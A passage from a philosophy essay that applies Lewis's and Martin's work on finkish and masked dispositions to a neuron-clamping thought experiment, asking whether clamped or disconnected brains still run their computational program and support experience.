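One way comes from work on dispositions. In 1994, C. B. Martin published a counterexample to the intuitive view that a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way on receiving the stimulus. On this view, a fragile glass is one that would break if someone struck it. David Lewis says in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) that philosophers had known about the counterexample long before Martin published it.

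Martin's counterexample is a device called an electro-fink. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes it as attached to a dead wire, which it makes live when it senses that a conductor is about to touch the wire. The wire is dead now but would conduct electricity if touched. When it works in reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor is about to touch the wire. Lewis points out that a fast circuit breaker would do nearly the same thing.

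Lewis's own example is closer to the idle clamp. A sorcerer resolves to make a fragile glass unbreakable the instant anything strikes it, but until then he only watches. The glass is exactly like the others from the same production line, and Lewis thinks that things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. He concludes that the glass is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if struck.

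Strictly speaking, the sorcerer is a fink because he would remove the glass's fragility. A clamp would overpower a neuron's threshold and synapses with current, without changing them. This makes it a mask, like packing material that leaves a glass fragile but blocks the process by which a blow would break it.

On this view, c is still disposed to fire only when enough of its neighbours do, and the clamp masks that disposition. The program consists of the neurons' own dispositions, so it runs in both types of Nothing. If running it is enough to see green, the subject sees green in both. Jones can also reason and decide as usual. Klein's dispositional account of computation fits this reply well.

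Lewis's revised definition of a disposition does not quite establish this. Under that definition, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it has an intrinsic property that, if retained long enough, would combine with the blow to cause breaking. This handles the case of the sorcerer, whose spell would remove the property. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition seems to fail for masks, because a packed glass would keep its structure and still not break. Similarly, a clamped neuron would keep its threshold and still not respond as usual.

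Lewis suggests describing the stimulus more carefully, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. Choi and Gundersen go further and say that packed glass has this disposition but is no longer disposed to break when struck. If they are right, a clamped neuron has also lost its simple disposition to follow its neighbours, which supports the view that the network now runs a different program.

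The mask reply seems better to me than that, since people pack glasses because they are fragile. Functionalists need to allow for outside interference anyway, because every brain would fail to follow its program if something strong enough overrode its neurons.

The paper ends with a suggestion close to this reply. It proposes that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals" rather than computational ones. Natural counterfactuals belong to the brain's composition, structure and dynamics, so nobody can erase them without physically altering the brain. But c's threshold is a physical property of this kind, and it also makes c follow its rule in the program. A functionalist can accept natural counterfactuals and add that a silicon neuron with the same responses to signals has the ones that matter. The authors would probably disagree, since they point out that brain tissue and computers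 respond differently to changes in temperature or acidity.

They also conclude that the main risk with machines is wrongly thinking they are conscious. The simulation gives little support for this, because the eraser works the same way on brains and machines, and the mask reply protects both if it succeeds.

### Where the system ends

The mask reply works only if the clamp is outside the system. Suppose the neurons had grown their own clamps, extra membrane channels that opposed any departure from one pattern of voltages. These channels would also do nothing on the green run, but it would be odd to compare them to packing material, because they would be part of how the neurons worked.

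Ordinary brains also contain parts that would intervene but don't, such as an inhibitory neuron that stays quiet throughout an experience. We would normally count such a neuron as part of the brain's program. A functionalist can't exclude the amplifier just because it is made of metal, so excluding it requires some other difference between it and the neuron.

According to the paper's discussion of the Turing machine, it doesn't matter whether the replay is internal or external, because an unexpected input shows that the organisation has changed. But this test shows only how the network and the clamp behave together. Similarly, if a packed glass survives a fall, that shows how the glass and its packing behave together, not that the glass was never fragile.

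When they discuss integrated information theory, they give a more useful criterion for whether the clamp is part of the neural network. The clamp reacts much faster than a neuron and responds to tiny changes in voltage, whereas neurons typically respond to all-or-none pulses, so they say it should not count as part of the network. But it still restricts what the network can do, which reduces Φ. Proponents of integrated information theory therefore can't use the mask reply, even if the clamp is outside the system.

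*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* formally defines a state's role by how the system would develop from that state under every admissible intervention, and it lists clamping as one kind of intervention. Whether the clamped brain keeps its structure therefore depends on what counts as part of the system. If the clamp is an intervention, the brain is still the same system and its structure includes what it would do with the clamp off, but if the amplifiers are part of the system, the structure has changed. The paper requires interventions to respect the system's own physical organisation, but this doesn't settle whether the amplifiers are part of the system.

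The same list includes lesions. If a lesion were an intervention on the same system, a brain would keep its old structure after a surgeon cut its links, because that structure would include what the brain would have done without the cuts. A defender of the account should say that cutting the links produces a different system, and explain why applying the clamp does not.

One possible criterion is whether a part helps the system respond differently to different situations. The inhibitory neuron does, because it fires only in some circumstances and the brain uses the difference. The amplifiers only keep activity matched to a single recording. An implant that detects the start of a seizure and stops it with a pulse is harder to classify. On a day without seizures, few people would think it had changed the patient's experience, although it had ruled out some things her brain might have done.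 After many years, it might be reasonable to count it as part of how her brain works. If the boundary is vague in such cases, a functionalist who thinks experience depends on that boundary will have to accept that experience can be vague too.

### Whether a cut link is a masked link

If a clamp only masks the neurons' dispositions, a functionalist might wonder whether isolating the neurons also only masks them. This question already arises with feedforward replay. The synapses and thresholds are still there, so the network keeps the dispositions that make up its program, even though the electrodes operate regardless of the signals the neurons send one another.

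But having a disposition is different from exercising it. If somebody saws a fragile glass in half, the glass breaks, but not because it is fragile. Similarly, during feedforward replay the network goes through the right states, but its own dispositions don't produce them. A functionalist can therefore require both that the dispositions remain and that they produce the trace. Feedback replay under green light meets both requirements, while feedforward replay meets only the first.

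Cutting the links removes some of the dispositions themselves. Lewis notes that dispositions can come in pairs. He and a certain disc are each disposed so that, if they came together, the disc would give him a sensation of yellow. They have these dispositions while they are apart, but he isn't seeing yellow then. Similarly, if somebody reconnected two isolated neurons, one would still send a pulse and the other would still respond to it. This means only that they could become parts of a working circuit. Neither neuron is disposed to affect the other as things are, because that requires a link between them and the surgeon has removed it.

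| Arrangement | Are the network's dispositions still there? | What produces the firing? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback replay, green light | Yes, but masked | The input nodes and the neurons |
| Feedback replay, red light | Yes, but masked | The same, except that a's amplifier replaces its input |
| Feedforward replay | Yes, but masked | The electrodes |
| Links cut, recordings playing | Those that needed the links are gone | The recordings |

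Some blocks are harder to classify. In Blackmon's waking case, the barriers between the neurons could count as masks, since removing them would restore the circuit. The light that blocks the synapses in the second step of the 2022 experiment looks more like a fink that has already acted, because it changes the receptors themselves. A functionalist who requires the trace to result from the network's dispositions doesn't have to decide whether a block masks the links or removes them. Either way, a neuron's firing no longer results from what its neighbours do, so the brain isn't running its old program.
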